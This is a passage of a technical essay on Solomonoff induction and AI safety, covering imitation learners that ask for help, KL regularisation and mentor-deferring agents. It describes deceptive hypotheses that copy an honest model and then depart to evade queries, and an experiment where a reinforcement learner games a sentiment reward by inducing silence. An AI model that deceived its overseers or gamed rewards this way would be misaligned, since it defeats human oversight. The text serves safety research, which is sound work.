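Accepting only approximations that assign zero probability to the same sequences would mean that they all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, whereas M was appealing because it ruled out none. An advocate of M could also say that M remains the true prior and the approximations are just tools for reporting it. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably only have a computable prior, so it isn't clear what it would mean to adopt M.

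The dilemma implies that no computable predictor inherits all of M's guarantees. A particular approximation may still predict well on the data people care about, and Bushnaq's bound still holds for every program within the limits. Convergence already gave little protection against the deceptive hypothesis on machine V, and by Neth's argument approximations lose even that. A badly chosen machine can only delay M from learning the truth, but it may permanently prevent an approximation from doing so.

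### From programs to neural networks

The computable predictors in widest use are trained neural networks. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that M describes what such networks do. They use a language model to compress a text x, then build a program from the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. The program restores x and lets the model continue it. Adding up the weights of these programs over all seeds gives a quantity M̄(x). Since M(x) includes these programs and many others,

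M̄(x) ≤ M(x).

Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄ towards M. After normalisation, M̄ gives the same predictions as the model.

This establishes less than the title suggests. M's error bound depends on M never falling below a certain level on the true sequence. M̄ is no greater than M, but that doesn't limit how far below M it can be, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to M̄. The construction also works with any computable predictor in place of the language model, including a poor one.

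For deceptive hypotheses, the treatment of the model's weights matters most. Wan and Mei build the weights into the reference machine, so they add nothing to the length of any program, even though a model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits to store. Any behaviour that training has put into the weights, honest or deceptive, also adds no length, like the sequence built into machine V. Even if the model approximates M on such a machine, that is no reason to expect M to assign the deception a lower prior probability.

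They also report an experiment on choosing the examples in a prompt. On spam, emotion and news classification, examples improved the model's performance more when it had low confidence in the right answer than when it had high confidence. This fits their account, but one could expect unfamiliar examples to be more informative without a theory about M.

In a separate dispute about whether training tends to produce scheming models, a critic rejected the whole comparison. The critic argued that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of varying lengths, so neither M nor the speed prior applies. The critic's opponent replied that the formalism was trivial to adapt to fixed-size algorithms, and the critic asked for an example.

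Cut-off induction is one such predictor. All of its programs have N bits, and it favours simple ones only because more of the N-bit strings implement them. This answers the critic's point about varying lengths. The critic is right about running time, because one pass through a network takes the same number of steps whatever its parameters are, so a time penalty can't favour one setting over another. The network's fixed size acts like a strict time limit. It excludes programs that simulate universes, but not programs that copy an honest predictor and depart from it on some recognisable input.

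It remains to show that networks favour simple functions in the way that programs do. Bushnaq proves a bound for a predictor that averages over all parameter settings within a large box, weighted by how well they have predicted so far. Take any setting w, and let C be minus log₂ of the share of the box whose predictions match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. After n predictions,

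log loss ≤ C + nε + log loss of w.

If one part in 2^1000 of the box matches w to within 0.01 bits on each prediction, the predictor loses at most 1,100 bits more than w over 10,000 predictions. Volume here replaces description length. The bound holds even if the inputs change completely after training, because the match has to cover all inputs. Like the bound for programs, it limits only the total loss. If two groups of settings make the same predictions throughout training, their relative weight stays equal to the ratio of their volumes, however differently they behave later.

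Whether volume in a network tracks program length is still open. *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, claimed that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction with limits on length, time and memory. Bushnaq now states this as two conjectures. The first is that an inductor over programs predicts as well as one over networks, to within the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a program can simulate a network. The second conjecture, the converse, is probably false in general, since a family of polynomials would count as a network under the post's definition but can't simulate a computer. It may hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but the proof turned out to be harder than Bushnaq expected.

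Real training also doesn't average over the whole box. It follows the slope of the loss from a random starting point to a single setting, which needn't lie in the region with the largest volume. But volumes have a practical advantage over program lengths, because researchers already estimate a related volume by random sampling near a trained network. That volume includes all settings that do well on average over the training data. Bushnaq asks whether the same method could estimate C. That would be harder, because C requires agreement on every possible input, including the rare ones on which a deceptive network would behave differently.

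## An imitation learner that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree

The predictors so far must give a forecast at every step, and their error bounds limit the total loss but not when it occurs. A predictor that can decline to answer might avoid the harmful errors. A deceptive hypothesis does harm only at a step where it contradicts the true one, so a predictor that still considers both can notice the contradiction and ask for help before it acts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) built a learner on this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

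The learner tries to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. Each of its hypotheses is a model of the demonstrator that gives probabilities for the next action after any history. A deceptive hypothesis here departs by recommending something the demonstrator would not do. Earlier theorems on imitation assumed that the learner practises in episodes that start afresh, so mistakes do not carry over from one episode to the next. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so a single mistake may have permanent effects.

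The hypotheses can be any finite or countable list with positive prior weights. One option is to use all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with weights proportional to 2^(−length). This choice makes the learner computable, and each extra bit that a deception adds to a program halves its prior weight, as it did for M.

### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

At each step, the learner does the following:

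1. It updates the weights of its hypotheses by Bayes' theorem, using only the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and retains each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any retained hypothesis gives, and takes the action with that probability.
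4. With the probability left over, θ, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two hypotheses remain, and one gives actions a and b probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. If the hypotheses are deterministic and recommend different actions, the lower probability is zero for every action and the learner is certain to ask. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) sums up the resulting principle as "Don't do anything I might never do" and uses this learner to restrain another agent.

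The threshold α lies between 0 and 1. At most 1/α hypotheses can pass it, because the nth in the ranking has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. A lower α makes the learner safer, since the true hypothesis is more likely to be retained, but it also leaves more hypotheses that can disagree. With only one deceptive hypothesis and α = 2^(−k), the true hypothesis passes as long as it is less than k bits longer than the deceptive one.

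Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits if some other set of probabilities comes to fit the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's true set. With α = 10^(−14), the learner asked for help an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. A run contains about 12,288 requests, so the learner handled about 96 per cent of them alone.

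### How often it asks, and what stays unlikely

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and A the number of possible actions. The first theorem is

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

Under this bound, the learner may keep asking forever, but less and less often. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. Two of the three factors of θ come from the squared disagreement between retained hypotheses, which has a finite total over the steps at which the learner sees the demonstrator act. The third is the probability that the learner sees the demonstrator act at a given step.

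The bound is very weak numerically. For the travel agent it is about 2 × 10^50, so a learner that asked at each of the first 10^50 steps would satisfy it. Since α must be below w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and are unsure whether it can be improved. When all the models are deterministic, counting hypotheses directly gives a tighter bound. Each query then eliminates at least one retained hypothesis, and no hypothesis with a prior weight below αw can be retained while the true one is. At most 1/(αw) hypotheses have at least that weight, so the learner asks at most 1/(αw) times, or about 1/w² if α is close to w.

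The second theorem concerns the condition on which all the safety results depend. The probability that the true model stays among the retained hypotheses forever is at least

1 − α/w.

If α is w/1024, or 10 bits below w, the learner discards the true hypothesis with probability at most 1 in 1,024. The proof relies on the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight never rising in expectation. This inverse starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

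While the true hypothesis is retained, the lowest probability that any retained hypothesis assigns to an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. Asking for help adds θ times the demonstrator's probability. The learner therefore takes any action with at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, and it never takes an action that the demonstrator has zero probability of taking. Both limits hold at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. M's error bound cannot provide this kind of guarantee.

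For events that the demonstrator might cause, though rarely, the factors 1 + θ multiply over time. Let P be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator always acts. Let Q be the probability that the learner brings it about while retaining the truth throughout, and let s be the right-hand side of the first theorem. The proof shows that

Q · exp(−(t²s/Q)^(1/3)) ≤ P.

As P goes to zero, so does Q, but extremely slowly. The inequality gives no limit below 1 unless P is less than exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). With two actions, w = 2^(−10), α = 2^(−20) and 1,000 steps, P has to be below e^(−3.8 billion), so the theorem gives no useful limit for an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a trillion runs. Christiano asked whether one could keep the probability of a catastrophe only slightly higher than it is under the demonstrator. Cohen thought the algorithm could do this but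 had not proved it, and he was 75 per cent confident that the problem was in the proof technique and not in the algorithm.

The theorems also assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They find it plausible that a good enough approximation on the list would also keep bad events rare. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they have no general advice on how to make one. The result about bad events also assumes that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the learner or the demonstrator chose an action.

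### Two deceivers and one true model

Suppose the list holds three deterministic models and α is 1 per cent. The true model always takes the safe action. One deceptive model is 28 bits long and first differs from it at step 1,000. The other deceptive model is 29 bits long and first differs from the true model at step 5,000. The outcome depends on the length of the true model.

| | True model of 30 bits | True model of 40 bits |
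|---|---|---|
| Truth's share of the weight at the start | 14.3% | 0.016% |
| Retained | Yes | No |
| Step 1,000 | Asks | Asks |
| Truth's share after the answer | 33.3% | 0.049% |
| Step 5,000 | Asks | Takes the false action |

When the true model is 30 bits long, the learner queries the demonstrator each time a false model departs from the true one. The demonstrator takes the safe action, which eliminates the model that departed. After two queries, only the true model is left. An imitator that sampled its actions from the full posterior would take the false action with probability 57 per cent at step 1,000 and, if it chose safely then, 67 per cent at step 5,000.

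With a true model of 40 bits, the learner still asks at step 1,000, but only because the two deceptive models disagree with each other. If both had departed at the same step with the same action, it would never have asked. Afterwards it retains a single hypothesis, so no other hypothesis disagrees when that one departs. Unlike M, which sees every true symbol, this learner sees the demonstrator's action only when it asks. With one retained hypothesis it never asks again, so the false model stays in control permanently. Lowering α to 0.01 per cent would have prevented this by keeping the true model among the retained hypotheses.

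A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) imagined deceptive models that imitate the true model perfectly until it has dropped off the learner's list, then all deviate from it at once. Cohen answered that this never happens if α is low enough, and happens soon if α is too high. The deterministic case supports his answer, because models that have all predicted correctly keep the same odds relative to each other.

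### One query for every deceiver

Christiano's first concern was the number of queries. In his example, one of N equally weighted hypotheses is true, and the learner faces N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same disastrous action. At every other decision, one false hypothesis predicts that the correct action would be disastrous, and the rest recommend that action. The learner always sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others and can't tell when that one is right, so it has to ask nearly every time.

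With N = 1,000, that means about 1,000 queries. By the halving argument, a predictor that followed the majority would make at most about 10 mistakes, but one of them would be the disaster. The usual logarithmic bound therefore applies only to a predictor that is allowed to make mistakes.

Cohen agreed that the number of queries can grow as 1/w and noted that his own bound was worse. If the true model is a trillion bits long, 1/w has about 300 billion digits.

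He doubted, however, that real learning would resemble the example for long. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth to have predicted some other text. Each such observation roughly halves the number of these competing hypotheses, so a trillion-bit model needs on the order of a trillion bits of evidence, not 2^(a trillion) queries. Eventually only hypotheses able to predict correctly remain, and the deceptive ones among them err on purpose. From then on, the number of queries depends on the deceptive hypotheses' weight relative to the truth.

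Kosoy turned this idea into an algorithm that uses deterministic hypotheses to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let δ be a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and ε an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all the deceptive hypotheses. The learner discards every hypothesis with prior weight below δ. At each step, it compares the total weight p₀ of the surviving hypotheses that recommend 0 with the total weight p₁ of those that recommend 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, the learner takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise, it asks for help.

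A lead of more than ε means that the honest hypotheses would have chosen the same action without the deceptive ones. Kosoy assumes that a predictor with only honest hypotheses is safe, and that asking is never harmful. When the learner does ask, the two totals are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, the surviving weight is down to around ε. Every further query eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, and only about ε/δ of those can be left. The total is therefore roughly

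log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2^(−20) and δ = 2^(−30), this comes to 20 + 1,024 queries, whereas 1/δ is about a billion. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Christiano accepted that this resolved the question for deterministic demonstrators. He expected the ratio to be squared, (ε/δ)², when the demonstrator acts partly at random, because a deceptive hypothesis can then shift the probabilities slightly.

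Small shifts are hard to detect. Suppose the demonstrator chooses a and b equally often, and a retained deceptive model gives them probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The learner takes a with probability 0.4, b with probability 0.5, and asks with probability 0.1, so b happens with probability 0.55. Each answer favours the true model over the deceptive one by only about 0.03 bits on average, so cancelling a 100-bit lead for the deceptive model would take about 3,400 answers.

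### A hundred bits in a trillion

The refined bound is useful only if the ratio of deceptive to true weight is moderate. Christiano wrote that, for models of a trillion bits, it would not surprise him if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective deceptive one, a difference of one ten-billionth of the model's length. He thought a smaller difference would be more surprising, unless a model's skills were very cleanly separated from its values. He gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. At a billion queries per second, 2^100 queries would take about 40 trillion years.

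Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter, because the deceptive model has to contain a way to compute the truth. He worked on the problem in case he was wrong. He also pointed out that a large ratio between the models' weights doesn't in itself require many queries. A single query eliminates one deceptive model with 2^100 times the true model's weight, provided α is low enough to retain the true model. The learner needs many queries only if many deceptive models depart from the truth at different steps.

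Christiano replied that a model 100 bits shorter than the truth has about 2^100 variants that are no longer than the truth, since one can add any 100 bits to it. Cohen accepted this. If the added bits have no effect, the variants all behave alike and one query still eliminates them all. But the bits can also encode the step at which a variant departs from the truth. By Hutter's formula, 100 bits are enough to specify any step up to about 2^87, leaving aside the constant for the code that reads the number. Every step in anyone's lifetime would then have a deceptive model that departs at that step and has at least as much weight as the truth, so the learner would have to ask for help at every step.

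Cohen and Christiano disagreed about when deceptive models would depart. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same steps, because some steps offer much more influence than others, so one query would deal with all of them. Christiano thought competent deceivers would avoid steps that many others choose, because the learner is likely to ask there. If the learner can make at most a billion queries and faces two billion competent deceivers, there must be some steps among the two billion best opportunities at which it asks with a probability of at most one half. Deceivers that found these steps would do, on average, at least half the damage possible at the two-billionth-best opportunity.

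Cohen answered that the learner doesn't choose its queries in advance but asks whenever a retained hypothesis departs from the others. As long as the truth is retained, a deceiver can't depart at any step without triggering a query. The deceivers could win only by triggering so many queries that the demonstrator lost patience and somebody raised α, and those that departed first would be eliminated without sharing in the gains. He compared them to soldiers who storm the front line so that others can win the battle. In his view, a deceiver that understood the algorithm would do best to admit defeat and settle for small shifts between actions that the demonstrator might take anyway.

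Cohen seems to be right about a learner whose α never changes and whose demonstrator always answers. Christiano's argument applies to a learner with a fixed budget of queries, which is more realistic. Cohen preferred to measure the burden of queries by the long-run share of steps at which the learner asks for help, so he counts a very late deception as a success if it still triggers a query. By that measure, a few deceivers spread over centuries are harmless, but a separate deceiver for every step is not.

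Kosoy at first argued that the ratio was unlikely to be large, then withdrew the argument because a simulation hypothesis can save so many bits on bridge rules. She proposed changing the prior instead. She would draw a program from the universal prior, then pass its output through a randomly wired finite-state machine. The number of states would come from a distribution with a very high average, so that even a complicated bridge rule would lower a hypothesis's weight only slightly. The simulators would then gain no advantage from a simpler output channel. Christiano replied, much as he did to her physicalist proposal, that this would remove only one of the simulators' advantages, and that any fault left in the prior might be enough for an attacker. Kosoy thought most faults would raise or lower the weights of the true and deceptive hypotheses together, leaving the ratio much the same.

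Even a moderate ratio could make the method computationally demanding. Christiano compared training a neural network to a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time. A learner that must check every retained hypothesis before acting might need ε/δ times as much computation. With the 2^10 of the earlier example, it would run about a thousand models for every action. Kosoy hoped that an efficient algorithm could use only a few plausible hypotheses, because a deceptive hypothesis is itself an efficient program and somehow considers both its own world and the one it is attacking. Christiano answered that such a program may find the truth by reasoning about it directly, which would not show how to write a search that finds it reliably.

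He also questioned whether it is always safe to stop and ask. If many systems use the same method, deceptive hypotheses might make all of them stop at the same moment, when people depend on at least some of them to act. The theorems assume that the demonstrator always responds within the same step, so under that assumption a query is harmless.

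## A reinforcement learner kept close to a Bayesian imitator

An imitator is meant to do only what its demonstrator would do. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward, can go beyond that, but rewards seldom capture everything the designers want. Developers of language models often combine the two by training a model to predict human text, then training it to earn reward while penalising it for writing text to which the original predictor assigns low probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and Hutter, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prove that this restraint can fail when the predictor is a Bayesian imitator with a prior like M's. The failure comes from copy-then-depart programs, which need not contain an agent.

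### The penalty for improbable behaviour

The penalty is called KL regularisation, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let π be the learner's policy and ξ the imitator, a mixture of models of the demonstrator. The divergence of π from ξ is

KL(π‖ξ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/ξ(a)],

summed over all sequences of actions a. It is the average amount of evidence that the actions would give an onlooker that π chose them and not ξ. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A learner that always takes an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1000 incurs 6.9 nats. If the imitator gives the action zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

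The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual form, in which the learner maximises its expected reward minus a coefficient λ times the divergence. Developers estimate the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) and usually add the reward at the end of the text. The penalty is meant to stop the learner from exploiting errors in the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* instead sets a strict limit on the divergence for all the learner's future actions together, whatever it observes.

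Other measures of distance protect less. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. A learner with a limit of 0.01 on this distance could take a disastrous action 1 per cent of the time even if the demonstrator would never take it. The four researchers prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more probable, and these are the actions the limit was meant to control.

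But limiting the divergence from the base policy protects people only if that policy is trustworthy, and an imitator merely approximates someone trustworthy. Suppose a demonstrator never presses a certain button, and the imitator, after limited data, gives pressing it a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator has learned well by the usual standard. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because the learner sometimes presses the button and the demonstrator never does.

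The 2025 conference version still describes all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularised, which is no longer a safe generalisation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent work that omits the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when λ is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model. The theorem below doesn't apply to systems trained without the penalty, but those systems also lack the protection whose limits the theorem describes.

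### What the demonstrator might do now

The theorem concerns the first time an event E occurs, where E can be anything that a program can recognise in the history of actions and observations. In one of the paper's examples, E occurs when the next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House. Let h be the history up to the first time E occurs, and let U be the rule that scores whole histories, such as the sum of all rewards. Let v be any target value below the best expected score the learner could achieve from h.

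Take any program s in the imitator's mixture, and build a second program s′ from it. Until E happens, s′ runs s. After that, it searches for a policy whose expected score exceeds v and predicts that the demonstrator will follow this policy. As a theory of a human being this is absurd, but nothing observed before E counts against it. The program s′ is longer than s by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits.

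The first two terms are the description lengths of the scoring rule and the event. The third is the length of a number that determines when the search stops. In that term, ξ(h) is the probability of the history under the mixture. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. d doesn't depend on the event, when it happens or how long the learner acts.

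The program s′ therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s, and it still has that share when E happens, because both programs have predicted the same things. Every program in the mixture has a copy of this sort, so the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. (The proof of Hutter's lower limit on M's errors used the same device.) All the copies now predict the same policy π. For every possible sequence a of later actions, then,

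ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a).

The ratio inside the logarithm is never more than 2^Δ, and so KL(π‖ξ) is at most Δ bits. (The published theorem divides Δ by log 2. In nats, the proof gives the tighter limit of Δ × 0.693.)

This bound does not depend on the demonstrator's character. The learner has the same limit whether the demonstrator would never seize control of the reward or would do so at once, provided that the demonstrator has not yet faced E. The argument also assumes that high reward is dangerous. The four researchers cite earlier work arguing that near-maximal reward tends to require unsafe behaviour, such as preventing people from interfering with the reward. If high reward does not require such behaviour, the learner in the theorem escapes its restraint but does no harm.

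### Twenty bits

Suppose Δ is 20 bits. The imitator then gives at least one chance in 1,048,576 to the demonstrator suddenly following the high-scoring policy, and the learner can adopt that policy for at most

20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats.

This penalty is the total over all the learner's remaining actions. The learner incurs nearly all of it with the first few actions to which the other programs assign zero probability. The imitator updates on these actions as if the demonstrator had taken them, so its posterior weight shifts to the copies, which predict everything the learner does next. Over a million actions, the penalty averages 0.000014 nats per action, so a developer who watched only the average would see almost no penalty.

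If a penalty with coefficient λ replaces the strict limit, the result depends on how much reward the learner gains by departing from the imitator. For a learner that produces a single output, the best policy multiplies the imitator's probability for each output by e^(reward/λ), then rescales. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful output a probability of 2^(−20), and this output earns g more than the others, which all earn the same reward. The odds are about 48 to 1 against the harmful output when g = 10λ, even when g is about 13.9λ, and about 460 to 1 in its favour when g = 20λ. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out a related limit. If the starting model gives bad outputs any probability, so does the best policy under the penalty, and making them rarer than that must lower the penalised reward.

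An imitator that acts on its own predictions is much less dangerous, because it would follow the one-in-a-million policy about one time in a million. The harm comes from a learner that looks for such unlikely policies. This is compatible with *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which rejects several arguments that advanced imitation of humans threatens extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016.

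Twenty bits is an optimistic estimate of Δ as a whole. The paper calls d small, but a program that searches through policies would take hundreds of bits in any familiar programming language. The third term isn't negligible either. If the mixture's log loss on the history totals a million bits, ξ(h) is about 2^(−1,000,000). By Hutter's formula, storing that exponent takes about 28.6 bits, and about seven more bring v within 1 per cent of the best achievable score. If Δ is 500 bits, the penalty is up to 347 nats, which would be prohibitive in a short conversation but averages at most about 0.00035 nats per action over a million actions.

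### Why more data hardly helps

A longer record of the demonstrator's behaviour makes the imitator more accurate, but does not necessarily make it safe to relax the limit, because more data affects the bound mainly by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented. The four researchers suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your life in the past month with the simplest one in your second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

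The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the step number is T" and relies on some very late steps having very short descriptions. The paper describes the bound as independent of the amount of training, but this leaves out that the stopping number can also become longer as the record grows. The effect is small, since a tenfold increase in the mixture's total loss adds about four bits.

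If a learner can wait for a suitable event, it can imitate the base policy until then. Its divergence stays at zero while it waits, so it keeps its whole allowance for later. At one action per second, step 2^32 comes after 136 years, so the learner can't rely on the step count alone to provide the event. Events in the world are more promising, but nobody has measured how many bits it takes to describe a typical one.

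### A teacher who says nothing

The paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The learner plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's replies. A second model, DistilBERT, rates how positive each reply sounds from 0 to 1, and this rating is the teacher's reward. Each conversation ends after 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the base policy, so the penalty measures how far the teacher's words depart from what Mixtral would have written for the teacher.

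The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Either the learner found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the learner learned nothing. They then gave the learner a budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the learner chooses how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program blends the learner's proposal with Mixtral's prediction to stay within that amount. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the learner gained little reward. Each learner trained for six million steps, and its budget rose gradually from zero over the first three million.

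With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many such replies fit into one conversation when neither side writes anything. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and maintaining it then took very little. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make every turn empty, but it still used almost all of it on moving towards silence.

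GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The figures are the share of comparisons that the first teacher in each pair won, with 95 per cent margins of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers also doubled the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The teacher's empty turns were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and they were more frequent with 20. The researchers recommend that developers pay attention to the total divergence instead of the average.

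A learner allowed 10 nats can consistently adopt behaviour that Mixtral predicts in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the learner is further from real conversations than from Mixtral's model of them. They offer no count to support this guess about the data. The small number of nats needed to stay silent is weaker evidence, since a good predictor of real text should also predict more blank lines after several of them.

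The experiment demonstrates one part of the argument in a real network. A learner can use a small allowance for divergence early on to move a predictor into a simple pattern that people seldom follow, and then continue the pattern with almost no further divergence. But Mixtral isn't a Solomonoff inductor, and the researchers didn't measure the description length of any hypothesis. They acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, whereas the policy in the theorem has a short description because a program can find it by searching for high scores. The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists within the divergence limit, not that training would find one.

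A reader of the forum post on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give a badly wrong answer. The reader suggested penalising text that looks abnormal in summary as well as token by token, because the strange conversations would probably have strange summaries. This might catch a silent teacher, but to get around the theorem it would need a better measure of what is normal than the imitator, which already gives the new behaviour as a whole a probability of 2^(−20).

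### Replacing the base policy

The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues as the base policy. This imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any retained model gives it. While the true model is retained, that probability is never higher than the demonstrator's. Every penalty measured against the imitator is then at least as large as it would be against the demonstrator, so any policy within the limit for the imitator is also within the same limit for the demonstrator.

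Suppose the demonstrator would take an action with probability one in a billion, while an ordinary Bayesian imitator gives it one in a million. If a learner always takes that action, its penalty is 13.8 nats with the ordinary imitator and at least 20.7 with the pessimistic one. If the demonstrator would never take the action, the penalty with the pessimistic imitator is infinite. These guarantees hold only if the threshold is low enough to retain the true model and the imitator keeps learning only from the demonstrator's actions. If the imitator also learned from the learner's actions, the learner could cause the true model to be dropped from the list by acting unlike it.

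When the retained models disagree completely, every action has an infinite penalty, and the learner has to stop or ask for help. The more serious obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. The four researchers call this an open question and report no experiment with the method. An ensemble of trained models might be a step towards an approximation, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

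Language models can now be combined by taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each output. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this rule, but rescales the results to add up to 1. Rescaling removes the probability that the pessimistic imitator would have reserved for asking. If the lowest probabilities add up to Z, an output's rescaled probability can be up to 1/Z times the probability the true model assigns to it. With Z = 0.9, it is at most about 11 per cent higher. If the models hardly agree, Z is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful.

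Some readers on the forum objected to the aim itself. One argued that the plan fails once you want an AI to do something you couldn't. Another replied that if past rewards tell us what to reward in a new situation, past behaviour can probably also tell us what is normal there. A third thought that rewards generalise further than behaviour, since we can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it are nothing a person would do. The paper concedes part of this, claiming a route only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

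### Turning the doubt into caution

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use cheap departures to restrain the learner. Their agent has a universal prior over environments and maximises expected reward without a KL penalty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. For every model of the world, there is another that agrees with it until E happens and then pays −L forever. If these models together have probability p after E, the agent's expected reward is at most

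1 − (L + 1)p.

Whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person. With p = 2^(−20), an L of about 2.1 million is enough to ensure the handover, and each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the agent's own reward-seeking policy is never the first to trigger E. If the mentors are short programs, that policy also never takes an action that all of them would avoid.

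This caution could require a great deal of supervision. In expectation, the agent defers for safety on at most L ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) steps, where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. With L = 2.1 million, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), the bound is about 14.5 billion steps, though the true number may be far smaller. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids harmless new achievements that the mentors couldn't have reached.

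Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is a theoretical design. It is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop that successor.
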